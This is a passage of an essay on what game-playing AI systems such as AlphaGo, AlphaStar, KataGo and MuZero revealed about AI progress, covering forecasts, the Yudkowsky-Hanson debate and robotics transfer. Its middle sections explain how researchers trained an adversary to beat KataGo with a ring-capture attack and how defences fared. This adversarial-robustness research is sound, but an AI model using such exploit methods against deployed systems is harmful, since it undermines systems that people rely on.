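AlphaStar's ten wins in December 2018 were limited as evidence. TLO, one of its two human opponents, played Protoss, which was not his usual race. Each game was also against a different agent, so neither player could find a weakness in one game and exploit it in the next. But the public argument was mostly about speed. DeepMind said it had kept the program to human rates of action, but many StarCraft players thought it had won by controlling its units faster and more precisely than a person could.

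*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies progress in AI, compares AlphaStar's speed with that of human players. AlphaStar was slower by the raw numbers in its second game against MaNa, averaging 180 actions per minute to his 270 and peaking at a rate of 495 to his 615 over five seconds. However, MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where nearly every action was a useful command.

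Korzekwa therefore looked at combat separately, taking about ten bursts from each of the five MaNa games and from 15 games between professionals:

- The professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and he found no clear case above about 450.
- AlphaStar kept up more than 400 for five seconds on 14 occasions and more than 500 on six, with perfect accuracy. Its lowest peak in a game it won against MaNa was just under 500.
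- One professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215, so a player does not need AlphaStar's speed to win at this level.

He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought the question harder to settle than many critics did. He had judged by eye which actions belonged to combat, and he is not an expert player. If he is right, the December games are weaker evidence of good strategy than the 10–0 score suggests. DeepMind later found that looser limits did not help AlphaStar, but this doesn't refute his conclusion, because the finding concerned the October 2019 version, which had a different interface.

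MaNa won the live game on 24 January 2019 by repeatedly flying a few units into AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar's army turned back each time to deal with them, so it never attacked. Korzekwa offers three possible explanations. First, the agent had to control a camera, which the December agents did not. Second, it had trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa, and agents with that little training had lost 94% of their games against the longer-trained ones. Third, all the agents may have had such flaws, and MaNa needed six games to find them. Korzekwa favoured the first two, partly because this agent seemed less willing to split its forces than the earlier ones, but he could not rule out the third.

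### What anonymous games could measure

From July 2019, AlphaStar played on the European public server against people who had agreed to the experiment but did not know which opponent was the program. The final agents played 30 games with each race and reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The design suited their aim of measuring the agent's strength against typical good opponents, but it prevented anyone from studying the program and returning with a plan.

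Some players later realised they had faced AlphaStar and shared recordings, mostly of versions before the final one. Korzekwa describes agents that trapped themselves behind their own buildings, crowded their units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one enemy, and stuck to a failing plan. He saw a resemblance to the mistake that MaNa had exploited. These agents still won most of their games, so an agent could have such flaws and still earn a high rating.

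DeepMind did test AlphaStar for weaknesses. As training went on, the league's exploiters beat the main agents less often, and the main agents did better against a separate group of agents trained to follow particular human strategies. Vinyals and colleagues took both trends as signs of growing robustness. But the opponents all came from DeepMind's own training methods, so the tests could reveal only weaknesses that agents trained this way could exploit.

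### Training a program to beat KataGo

Nobody has published an outside attack on OpenAI Five or AlphaStar, and neither company released its finished system. The strongest later evidence comes from KataGo, which anyone can download. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

The adversary started from random play and learned only from games against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. An ordinary AlphaZero-style search assumes the opponent chooses moves the way the program does, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal weights.

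The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of games, but only against a KataGo that did little or no search. The researchers blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while a pass could still change the result, then trained the adversary again.

The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues judged much stronger than the best human players. Extra search helped KataGo, but even at ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

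The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats any amateur. Evidently, such rock-paper-scissors cycles can survive at superhuman strength. Earlier theory had suggested that they fade in games like Go as players get better, and AlphaZero's success with plain self-play had seemed to fit that.

The adversary wins by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. In Go, a group of connected stones stays on the board while at least one empty point touches it, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of these points. The adversary puts a small group inside KataGo's area, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed loop of stones. The adversary then surrounds the loop from the outside and gradually fills the empty points beside it. A person would notice the danger and could easily prevent it, but KataGo plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically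 stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before it loses the ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, adds that this estimate can stay high many moves after the ring can no longer be saved.

One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

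AlphaZero may have had a similar problem. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero running 800 simulations per move. They estimated that this replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon won hardly any games. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

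*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports a more thorough test of three defences against newly trained attackers. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued and expanded. The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with 18% of the defender's practice games played against the latest attacker. The third replaced KataGo's usual network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighbourhoods, might learn a rule for identifying safe groups that fails on large ones.

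| Defended program | Simulations per move | New ring attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first row comes from Wang and colleagues and the third from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The defences made attacks harder. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation behind the nine-round defender, won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. The researchers also found a new mistake unrelated to rings. The December 2023 KataGo would give away two stones for no reason, which brought one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. That attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations.

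In the nine-round experiment, each defender quickly learned to beat its current attacker more than 95% of the time, then lost to the next variation. A beginner who could count the empty points around a ring would not need a separate lesson for each shape. The defenders seem to have learned particular shapes instead of the general idea, which resembles what happened to agents trained on too few CoinRun levels.

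*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported a more hopeful result with a network that mixes the two designs. On 24 games supplied by Wang's team, it cut the probability of a successful attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. But recorded games are a fixed test, and earlier defences also did well against attacks that did not adapt. The vision-transformer experiment had left self-play as a leading possible cause of the weakness. Here, both networks had learned from a million human games, in which rings are also rare, rather than from self-play. The conventional one was still vulnerable, which is a reason to doubt that self-play alone causes the problem.

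Wang and colleagues thought that training against a varied population, as in AlphaStar's league, might be more robust than plain self-play. Nobody has tried this at full strength in Go.

### Whether people are any less exploitable

Only the first attacker had to put great effort into finding the ring attack. The adversary used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, equivalent to some six years on one graphics processor. Pelrine then needed only game records to learn the attack, and the people who copied him needed only an explanation. Defenders of these programs can still argue that the flaw hardly affects how useful KataGo is to professionals and enthusiasts, who had used the program since 2019, apparently without anybody exploiting it.

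They can also reply that people are exploitable, and that the comparison is unfair to machines because nobody can hold a grandmaster's play fixed, query it millions of times and train an opponent against it. If someone could, they might well uncover odd mistakes in human play.

This is a good argument against treating the ring attack as proof that KataGo is weak, but it is less convincing about the kind of error KataGo made. A person who loses a ring once will watch for it in the next game. Korzekwa made the same point about StarCraft, where professionals do not win tournaments by repeatedly drawing the same obvious mistake out of an opponent. KataGo had to be retrained, and even then it learned to handle only some rings.

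In ordinary games KataGo is still stronger than any person, though perhaps by less than many people assumed. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game heavily but beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours. He avoided fights and protected his lead, so the match tested ordinary strength rather than the ring flaw. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported that most observers had expected him to lose, because KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly at this handicap.

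Whether a program like KataGo counts as superhuman depends partly on whether the word refers to its average play or its worst play. A participant in the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked a more useful question: does KataGo have one or two bugs that more training could remove, or a very large number of errors that new attackers could find? The evidence from later experiments is mixed. Most of the reliable attacks are versions of the ring, which suggests one persistent weakness, but the gift of two stones shows that KataGo has at least one other.

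Skeptics can cite the ring attack as evidence that a system can play Go very well without concepts that beginners learn in an afternoon. It is weaker evidence that the four systems were narrow, because far more general systems have similar weaknesses. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that large language models and image classifiers also fail on inputs designed to defeat them.

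## How researchers and forecasters read the results at the time

Most of the transfer experiments and the attacks on KataGo came after the argument over the four systems had begun. People arguing between 2016 and 2019 had to judge the systems without this evidence, but some wrote down odds, dates or reasons specific enough to check.

### Forecasts for Go

The claim that AlphaGo arrived ten years early rests on the opinions of a few specialists, such as Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. Nobody had polled experts systematically, and some had expected a win sooner. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved one form of poker, said in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted they would pass the best humans in about four years, which was off by one year.

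On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015), a user of the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether a Go program would beat a professional in 2016. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui that October, but DeepMind did not announce it until January. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) cites the site's odds as a sign that AlphaGo was "one of the more unexpected events in AI history". The odds are weaker evidence of surprise than this suggests, because the question covered only one year, and someone who expected a win in 2017 or 2018 would also have given a low number.

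After the Fan Hui result, many experts still favoured Lee Sedol. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that he might well win, and CNRS News reported the view that he would have beaten the October program comfortably. DeepMind's engineers agreed about the October program. On the prediction site Good Judgment Open, one forecaster gave AlphaGo a 5% chance of winning and ranked this among the five most confident of about 50 forecasts. The forecaster reasoned that Fan Hui would be lucky to win one game in ten against Lee, yet had won two informal games against AlphaGo.

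That comparison was sensible, but AlphaGo gained 595 points on DeepMind's rating scale between the October and March matches. This implies that the March version would have won about 97% of games against the October one. Only DeepMind could measure the improvement before the March match.

Forecasters then moved towards AlphaGo. After Lee had lost twice, 73 people answered Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, with a combined forecast of 25% and a middle range from 10% to 59%. If the games were independent and Lee had the same chance *p* of winning each, then 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.25, so *p* is about 9%. Lee won the fourth game, but one win in three doesn't show that 9% was wrong.

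### What researchers expected next

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, about two months after the Seoul match, for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). For each of 32 milestones, a random group of at least 24 respondents estimated the probabilities. Each forecast below is the time by which the group's average probability of AI reaching the milestone was 50%.

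| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Position at the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (early 2020) | Pluribus had beaten professionals, though not in that tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 6 years (mid-2022) | AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster and won an exhibition against a former world champion |
| Outperform professional testers on every Atari game, with no knowledge of particular games | 8.8 years (early 2025) | Not reached |
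| Play a randomly chosen computer game like a novice after under ten minutes' play | 12.4 years (late 2028) | Not reached |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 17.6 years (early 2034) | Not reached: AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to pass the version that beat Lee |

Programs reached the poker milestone roughly when researchers had forecast, and the StarCraft milestone two or three years early if AlphaStar's exhibition counts. Neither milestone limited how much a program could practice. The researchers expected it to take about three times as many years for a program to win at Go with a human amount of practice as to win at StarCraft with any amount. The field already saw strength and efficient learning as separate achievements in 2016, and by 2019 only strength had come ahead of forecast.

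Some milestones outside games also came earlier than forecast. Respondents predicted that a program would be able to write simple Python code from a specification and examples in 8.2 years, or by about 2024. GPT-3 could write simple programs in 2020.

Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, published his predictions in early 2017. He gave a 50% chance that an AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, and a 90% chance that no human would beat a program like the Seoul version of AlphaGo in a five-game match. Both predictions came true, the first in December 2018, when AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa. He also gave a 70% chance of a really impressive result in transfer learning during 2017, but later judged, with advice from a transfer learning expert, that none had appeared.

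Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have scored by always answering 50%. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. His failed transfer forecast scored 0.7² = 0.49, while an 80% forecast that came true scored only 0.04. His forecasts were best where he could extend a numerical trend, and worst where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a subfield was.

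### How far AlphaGo departed from the trend

Brundage had also analysed AlphaGo between the Fan Hui and Lee matches. He accepted that it was an impressive achievement and asked how surprising it was given the resources behind it. Earlier research suggested that those resources would explain much of the achievement. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) had estimated that better algorithms typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. On those figures, hardware supplies between half and two-thirds of the total improvement, and progress is fairly smooth from year to year.

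He made four adjustments:

- *Hardware.* The largest version of AlphaGo used far more processors than any earlier Go program had reported, and extra hardware alone had taken it from amateur to professional strength.
- *Rival programs.* Others were already improving quickly by adding neural networks. Facebook's program, the work of one or two people, had risen two or three amateur grades in a few months.
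- *Effort.* DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project, including specialists in computer Go.
- *Data.* AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games, and Brundage had not yet checked what rival programs had learned from.

He concluded that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of the trend in reported results, but that it was unclear whether it beat a trend adjusted for money and effort. One rough check is to compare AlphaGo with Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in DeepMind's tournament. AlphaGo's weakest configuration was about 270 points stronger, and the complete single-machine program was 961 points stronger. The new method was better even with little hardware, but much of the improvement also depended on more hardware. The comparison is loose because the two programs ran on different kinds of processor.

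Brundage expected his point about data to be tested, because DeepMind had said it might train AlphaGo by self-play alone, which he wrote would be more impressive. DeepMind reported doing this with AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and the program used only four of Google's chips to choose its moves. His adjustment for human data therefore no longer applied, but his adjustment for hardware applied more strongly to training, which now took far more computing power.

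He found the same problem when he reviewed his Atari forecasts in 2018. He had predicted that the best program's median score would reach 300–500% of a human tester's, and a system called Ape-X scored 434%. But Ape-X used a great deal of computing power, and the best result with computing resources like those of 2016 was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an expert he consulted, said that such comparisons partly reflected the resources available to researchers.

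*Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, applied the trend argument to chess. It pointed out that computer chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for decades while computers became exponentially faster. Readers objected that its graph left out AlphaZero. AlphaZero strikingly changed how programs played chess, but it barely changed the trend in their strength. Its scores against Stockfish imply a lead of about 100 rating points in the 2017 match and about 50 in the longer one, whereas Go programs had gained more than 3,000 points between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Zero.

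Brundage saw AlphaGo as progress in general methods for building narrow systems. He thought the field had not yet had comparable success with methods for building general systems, and that transfer learning was the area to watch.

Other early reactions were similarly divided. Future of Life Institute (2016) published one researcher's view that AlphaGo was a more significant advance in machine learning than Deep Blue, though only Deep Blue had beaten a world champion at that point. After the Seoul match, Littman (2016) called AlphaGo's win "a relatively narrow achievement" in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*.

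In a LessWrong thread on AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, one participant objected to treating it as the discovery of a foundation of intelligence, because people could have said the same when programs mastered checkers or chess. Another replied that superhuman vision followed by superhuman Go meant that superhuman ability at everything was getting near, because the brain uses similar circuits for all these tasks. In a separate comment, a participant called AlphaGo a big deal for Go but not a very big one for general intelligence, and doubted that its core techniques would work well with chance and hidden information. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar later handled both, but without AlphaGo's search.

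### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

The fullest argument about what the Go results implied took place in October 2017 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had debated since 2008 whether an AI could "foom", or improve within weeks or hours until it was far more capable than anything else. Yudkowsky thought this likely and believed that a few insights into an AI's basic design would matter most. Hanson expected progress to depend on a large stock of knowledge and on many specialised parts from many companies, so that no single project could race ahead.

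Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued as follows:

1. On Hanson's view, an AI should need a great deal of human knowledge about each field. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and became stronger.
2. It should also need components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero had a simple design, with one network, and came from one laboratory.
3. Capability should rise slowly. In Go it went from no threat to professionals to far beyond them in about two years, although no program had improved its own design.
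4. AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". But if abilities can rise this fast without whatever makes people general, there is little reason to expect a slow rise once an AI has it.

He added that he had not predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its improvement.

Hanson replied that people had long used simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms for ordering lists and linear regression for making predictions, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software, he argued, combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and its makers spend most of their effort managing the complexity. He therefore doubted that AlphaGo Zero was the last tool needed for general intelligence, "or even remotely close". Progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and at past rates he thought broad human-level AI might take centuries.

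Yudkowsky's argument about human knowledge was right for Go, chess and shogi, but AlphaStar and OpenAI Five gave it much less support. In ablation tests, AlphaStar barely learned to play without human games. OpenAI Five used almost no human games but relied on a reward table that people had written. DeepMind's lead was also short-lived. Facebook reproduced AlphaZero, and by 2019 one developer had built a stronger Go program with far less computation.

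There is better evidence for his emphasis on architecture. In DeepMind's tests, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 rating points. A comment on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, described smaller gains in Arimaa, a board game that its inventor designed to be hard for computers. According to the comment, the winning program gained about 400 points in its final year, from a couple of changes that added 80 each, a few that added 25 to 35, and many small ones. Hanson would expect this pattern. Both patterns occur, so one game cannot show which is typical.

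His fourth step is the weakest, because it infers the speed of progress in everything from the speed of progress in Go. He anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, while the real world contains facts that take experience to learn. He answered that people should write this down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it. That was fair, but none of the four systems could provide such evidence, because they all trained on programs that simulated the whole task.

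Hanson's comparison with sorting and regression underrates AlphaZero in one respect. A person has to work out how to apply regression to each problem, whereas AlphaZero found its own strategies for chess, shogi and Go. But he was right that one more good tool does little to show how many others general intelligence would require.

In the discussion Hanson also argued that a big discovery counts as evidence for fast progress only if the periods without one count against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a result like AlphaGo Zero is twice as likely if general AI is near as if it is far off, and that a year without such a result is 0.9 times as likely. One breakthrough then doubles the odds that general AI is near, and seven years without one multiply them by 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which brings them almost back to where they started. The argument is valid, but its force depends on how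 many years passed without a breakthrough. One of his critics pointed out that in the six years before AlphaGo Zero, neural networks had also transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games.

Another problem with his estimate of centuries is that it averages the past rates of progress in many fields, and so assumes that they will keep advancing one by one. If a single method improved many fields at once, the average could rise suddenly. AlphaGo Zero could not settle whether a method could do this, because it worked on only one kind of task.

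Two of Yudkowsky's readers disagreed about whether the method would work on chess. Zvi Mowshowitz expected it to work with almost no changes. A commenter called gjm doubted it, because chess rewards fast, simple evaluation, and suspected that a chess program would do best with no neural network at all. AlphaZero beat Stockfish less than two months after Yudkowsky's post. The commenter then calculated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power, and that the same increase would have raised Stockfish's rating by about 240 points, more than AlphaZero's actual lead. This was a reasonable defence at the time, but later programs settled the question, since Stockfish itself now uses a small neural network.

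### AlphaStar and the missing reasoning

The LessWrong post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* made the skeptical case a few days after DeepMind published its Grandmaster result in 2019 (RL is reinforcement learning and AGI is artificial general intelligence). Its writer, who had watched a lot of StarCraft II, was impressed that trial and error worked at all in so large a game. But to the writer, AlphaStar seemed to carry out a few well-practised plans with excellent control of its units, and hardly reacted to its opponents.

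The writer's explanation was that AlphaStar could not reason "if I did X then they could do Y". The league was a substitute, because agents that did X would lose to others that did Y, and training would then change them. But agents could learn the right response this way only to strategies that some agent in the league had used. AlphaStar's Zerg agents relied on early attacks, for example, so its agents of other races had little practice against Zerg players who built up for a long game. The writer considered the lack of such if-then reasoning the biggest known obstacle to general intelligence.

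Readers found mistakes in some of the details:

- The post reported that AlphaStar almost never took a game from the very best players and suggested that DeepMind had given up. A newer version then beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, 4–1 in exhibition games, and the writer withdrew the suggestion. Serral was not playing on his own equipment, and another player at the same event won 7–3.
- In the post's most vivid example, AlphaStar walled in its own units, then destroyed a building to free them when it could simply have lifted it out of the way. One reader traced the recording to a version from the middle of training.
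- AlphaStar did scout its opponents' buildings, though less well than it did other things. One reader who had denied this changed their mind after two of the people behind the project showed examples in an interview.

The most important objection came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who asked what "genuine causal reasoning" meant in the post. AlphaZero's network plays Go at about Fan Hui's level without any search, even in positions that weren't in its training, which is hard to describe as a list of rules like "if I see X, I do Y". Christiano saw causal reasoning as one more kind of computation that a large enough network could learn through training. He thought the main questions were how large the network had to be (he guessed between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters) and whether it could learn by copying people instead of by trial and error.

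One reply was that AlphaZero's network had learned from the results of tree search, which StarCraft II doesn't allow. Christiano thought learning from search made training perhaps ten times faster, without changing what a network could learn in principle. OpenAI Five partly supports him, because its memory held predictions about events a minute or two ahead, although it had no built-in planner. The ring attack on KataGo supports the post, since a network that had learned how capture works in general should not have needed retraining for each new shape of ring. The evidence from these two systems can't settle whether a much larger network would learn general reasoning, as Christiano predicted.

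The thread also contains a later check on AlphaStar's originality. In early 2019, players were excited that it built more workers than usual as insurance against raids. By the end of 2020, after about 1,000 games in a leading professional league, nobody seemed to have adopted the practice for that purpose.

### Whether the games changed anyone's timeline

In the 2016 survey, researchers on average gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. The survey took place after the Seoul match, so it cannot show whether AlphaGo had already changed their minds. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed a similar group for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), mostly in September and October 2019, when AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and the first AlphaStar matches were all public. The date for a 50% chance was 2060, compared with 2058 when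 the 2016 answers were calculated in the same way.

The 2019 question set a slightly lower bar, which if anything should have produced an earlier date. Zhang and colleagues also asked people who had answered in 2016 the original question again. For the 49 they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people the change could easily be chance, but there is no sign in it that three years of victories in games had shortened their timelines.

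Forecasts of this kind vary widely with the wording of the question and the background of the respondent. In 2016 the average answer was 45 years when the question was about tasks and 122 years when it was about occupations, although the two questions are logically almost the same. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, against 74 for those who had studied in North America. Differences this large could have hidden a modest effect of the game results.

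Forecasts for some abilities did change. The predicted date for an AI that could write a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggested that advances in language processing might be the reason, which would mean that progress in language had changed researchers' minds more than progress in games.

At the end of 2019, a careful reader of these records could have concluded that tasks with a fast simulator and a clear score would probably be solved sooner than most people expected, because researchers had tended to predict game milestones a few years too late. The records gave no similar reason to bring forward forecasts about learning from little practice or transferring skills to new tasks. The best clue about general intelligence was GPT-2, which used a simple design and a great deal of text and needed no simulator. Together, the game results and GPT-2 were a reason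 to take early dates for general intelligence more seriously, but not to settle on one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, commented under Yudkowsky's post in 2020 that he thought many of its points also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A standard design with enormous computing power had beaten many specialised programs without extra training on their tasks, and a year later scaling it up was enough to improve it greatly. He was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead, and in 2021 he put GPT-3's lead at a year or two. One of Yudkowsky's main points, that AlphaGo Zero had discarded human knowledge, does not carry over, because the GPT models learned from vast amounts of human writing.

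*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written after GPT-4's release in 2023, judged that Hanson's predictions in the original debate had held up slightly better. Hanson had expected improvements to spread easily between projects and had given more weight to computing power. The review counted AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky on the role of human knowledge, and GPT-4's training data as evidence for Hanson. It overstated the need for OpenAI's Dota 2 agents to start from human data, since their human help came mostly as rewards and scripts. One commenter thought Yudkowsky had been clearly better on how general a single architecture could be and how soon powerful AI would come, and Hanson better on the need for computing power and enormous investment.

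## Use of the methods outside games, and general models that play games

Forecasters in 2019 had little evidence on the skeptics' fourth claim, that what the game systems learned would not carry over to open-ended tasks. There is now much more. Nobody has reported using the four systems' trained networks for anything but their own games, so the skeptics were right about the agents. But some of the algorithms and engineering were later used in other work.

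### Robot hands and fusion machines

In August 2018, OpenAI published *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, in which Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues taught a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm to a requested orientation. They used OpenAI Five's training software, which spreads PPO over many machines, "without any modifications". They trained a new network from scratch, so OpenAI reused the algorithm and the engineering but not the agent.

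The network practised in a rough simulator. The real hand bends its fingers by pulling tendons, for example, while the simulator applied force directly at the joints. The team therefore trained on many versions of the simulator at once, with different friction, weights, motor strength and lighting, and added delays and small random pushes. This raised the simulated practice needed from about 3 years to about 100, which the system could generate in 50 hours. The table gives the median number of turns in a row, up to a maximum of 50, before the hand dropped the block or got stuck.

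| Training | Tested on | Median turns in a row |
|---|---|---|
| All variations | Simulator | 50 |
| All variations | Real hand | 13 |
| Friction, weights and similar properties fixed | Real hand | 2 |
| No variations | Real hand | 0 |

Each real-hand figure comes from only ten trials, and the fully varied version managed 50 turns in one trial and one in another. Still, the result partly answers Finn's objection that the game successes all came from worlds a program could simulate perfectly, because the method worked on the real hand despite an imperfect simulator, although much less well than in simulation. Performance also depended on the object. After further training on an eight-sided prism, the median on the real hand was 5 turns, and with a ball the team never got more than a few turns in a row.

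A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used the same software for a harder task. They let a program set the ranges instead of choosing them by hand. Training began with a single version of the simulator. The program widened a range when the network did well at its edge, such as the highest friction so far, and narrowed it when the network did badly there. Over several months the network accumulated about 13,000 years of practice, compared with OpenAI Five's 45,000.

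An ordinary program worked out the moves to solve the cube, and the network only controlled the hand that carried them out. The best version completed a full scramble of 43 steps in two trials out of ten, and at least half of it in six. These trials used a cube with internal sensors that measured how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, the hand never completed the full sequence. The length of the task explains part of the low success rate, since a hand that completes each step 96% of the time would finish 43 in a row only about 17% of the time.

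The network also adapted during use. Its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and when the researchers disabled a joint in the simulator, failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. This is a limited form of learning, because the network was adjusting to different physics within one task. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes a later system that turned blocks using far less computing power and a hand costing about a tenth as much, so the result did not depend on OpenAI's budget.

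DeepMind used a similar approach in nuclear fusion research. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a hot gas, called a plasma, in place. Engineers normally design a set of separate controllers for each plasma shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced them with one neural network that set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The network trained for one to three days on 5,000 parallel copies of a physics simulator, then ran on the real machine in Lausanne without further adjustment. In the basic test, the plasma's edge was on average 0.75 centimetres from its target, within the 2-centimetre goal. The team also kept two plasmas in the vessel at once for a fifth of a second.

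This system kept almost nothing specific to AlphaZero. It used no tree search or self-play, and people wrote its reward by combining measures such as the distance between the actual and desired plasma shapes. For each new shape, they adjusted the reward and trained a new controller. When the simulated plasma entered conditions that the team knew the simulator handled badly, the program ended the attempt with a penalty, so the network learned to avoid them. The work shows that reinforcement learning in a simulator can produce a controller for a fast and delicate real machine. It also depended on physicists being able to write a good simulator, and many open-ended tasks have no such simulator.

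### A learned substitute for the rules

DeepMind's MuZero, by contrast, kept nearly all of AlphaZero and changed the part that critics had singled out, its use of the exact rules to look ahead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three learned functions:

1. The first turns what the program has observed, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
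2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. The third takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward, as AlphaZero's network does.

The tree search then works much as before, but it moves through hidden states instead of real positions. For training, the program takes a stretch of a game it has played, applies the next five actual moves to the learned functions, and compares the predictions with the results. The quantity it tries to reduce is

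*loss* = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + *c*‖*θ*‖²

where the sum covers the starting position and the five steps after it. The value error, the policy error and the last term work much as they did for AlphaGo Zero. No term rewards MuZero for reproducing the board, so the hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't affect which move is best.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Bengio had warned that small errors in a learned model would add up as a program looked further ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested something close to this in Go by giving MuZero, which had learned from searches of about 0.1 seconds a move, up to ten seconds a move. It still played as well as a program searching with the exact rules.

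In Atari, search added much less. Scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move, and the network played well with only one, when it was following its policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the learned model might be less accurate in Atari. Even so, MuZero's median score over 57 games was 2,041% of a human tester's, above the previous record of 1,921%.

MuZero widened the range of tasks that one algorithm could handle, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Each Atari network was trained on 20 billion frames, about ten and a half years of play. A version designed to need less practice used about 39 days of play per game and reached a median human-normalized score of 731%. Both versions learned by playing the real game. The first MuZero was also designed for games where an action always leads to the same result, and it could not handle games with hidden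 information, such as poker. Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped the method would extend to areas without a perfect simulator, such as robotics, but their paper did not test it there.

### Mathematics with an automatic referee

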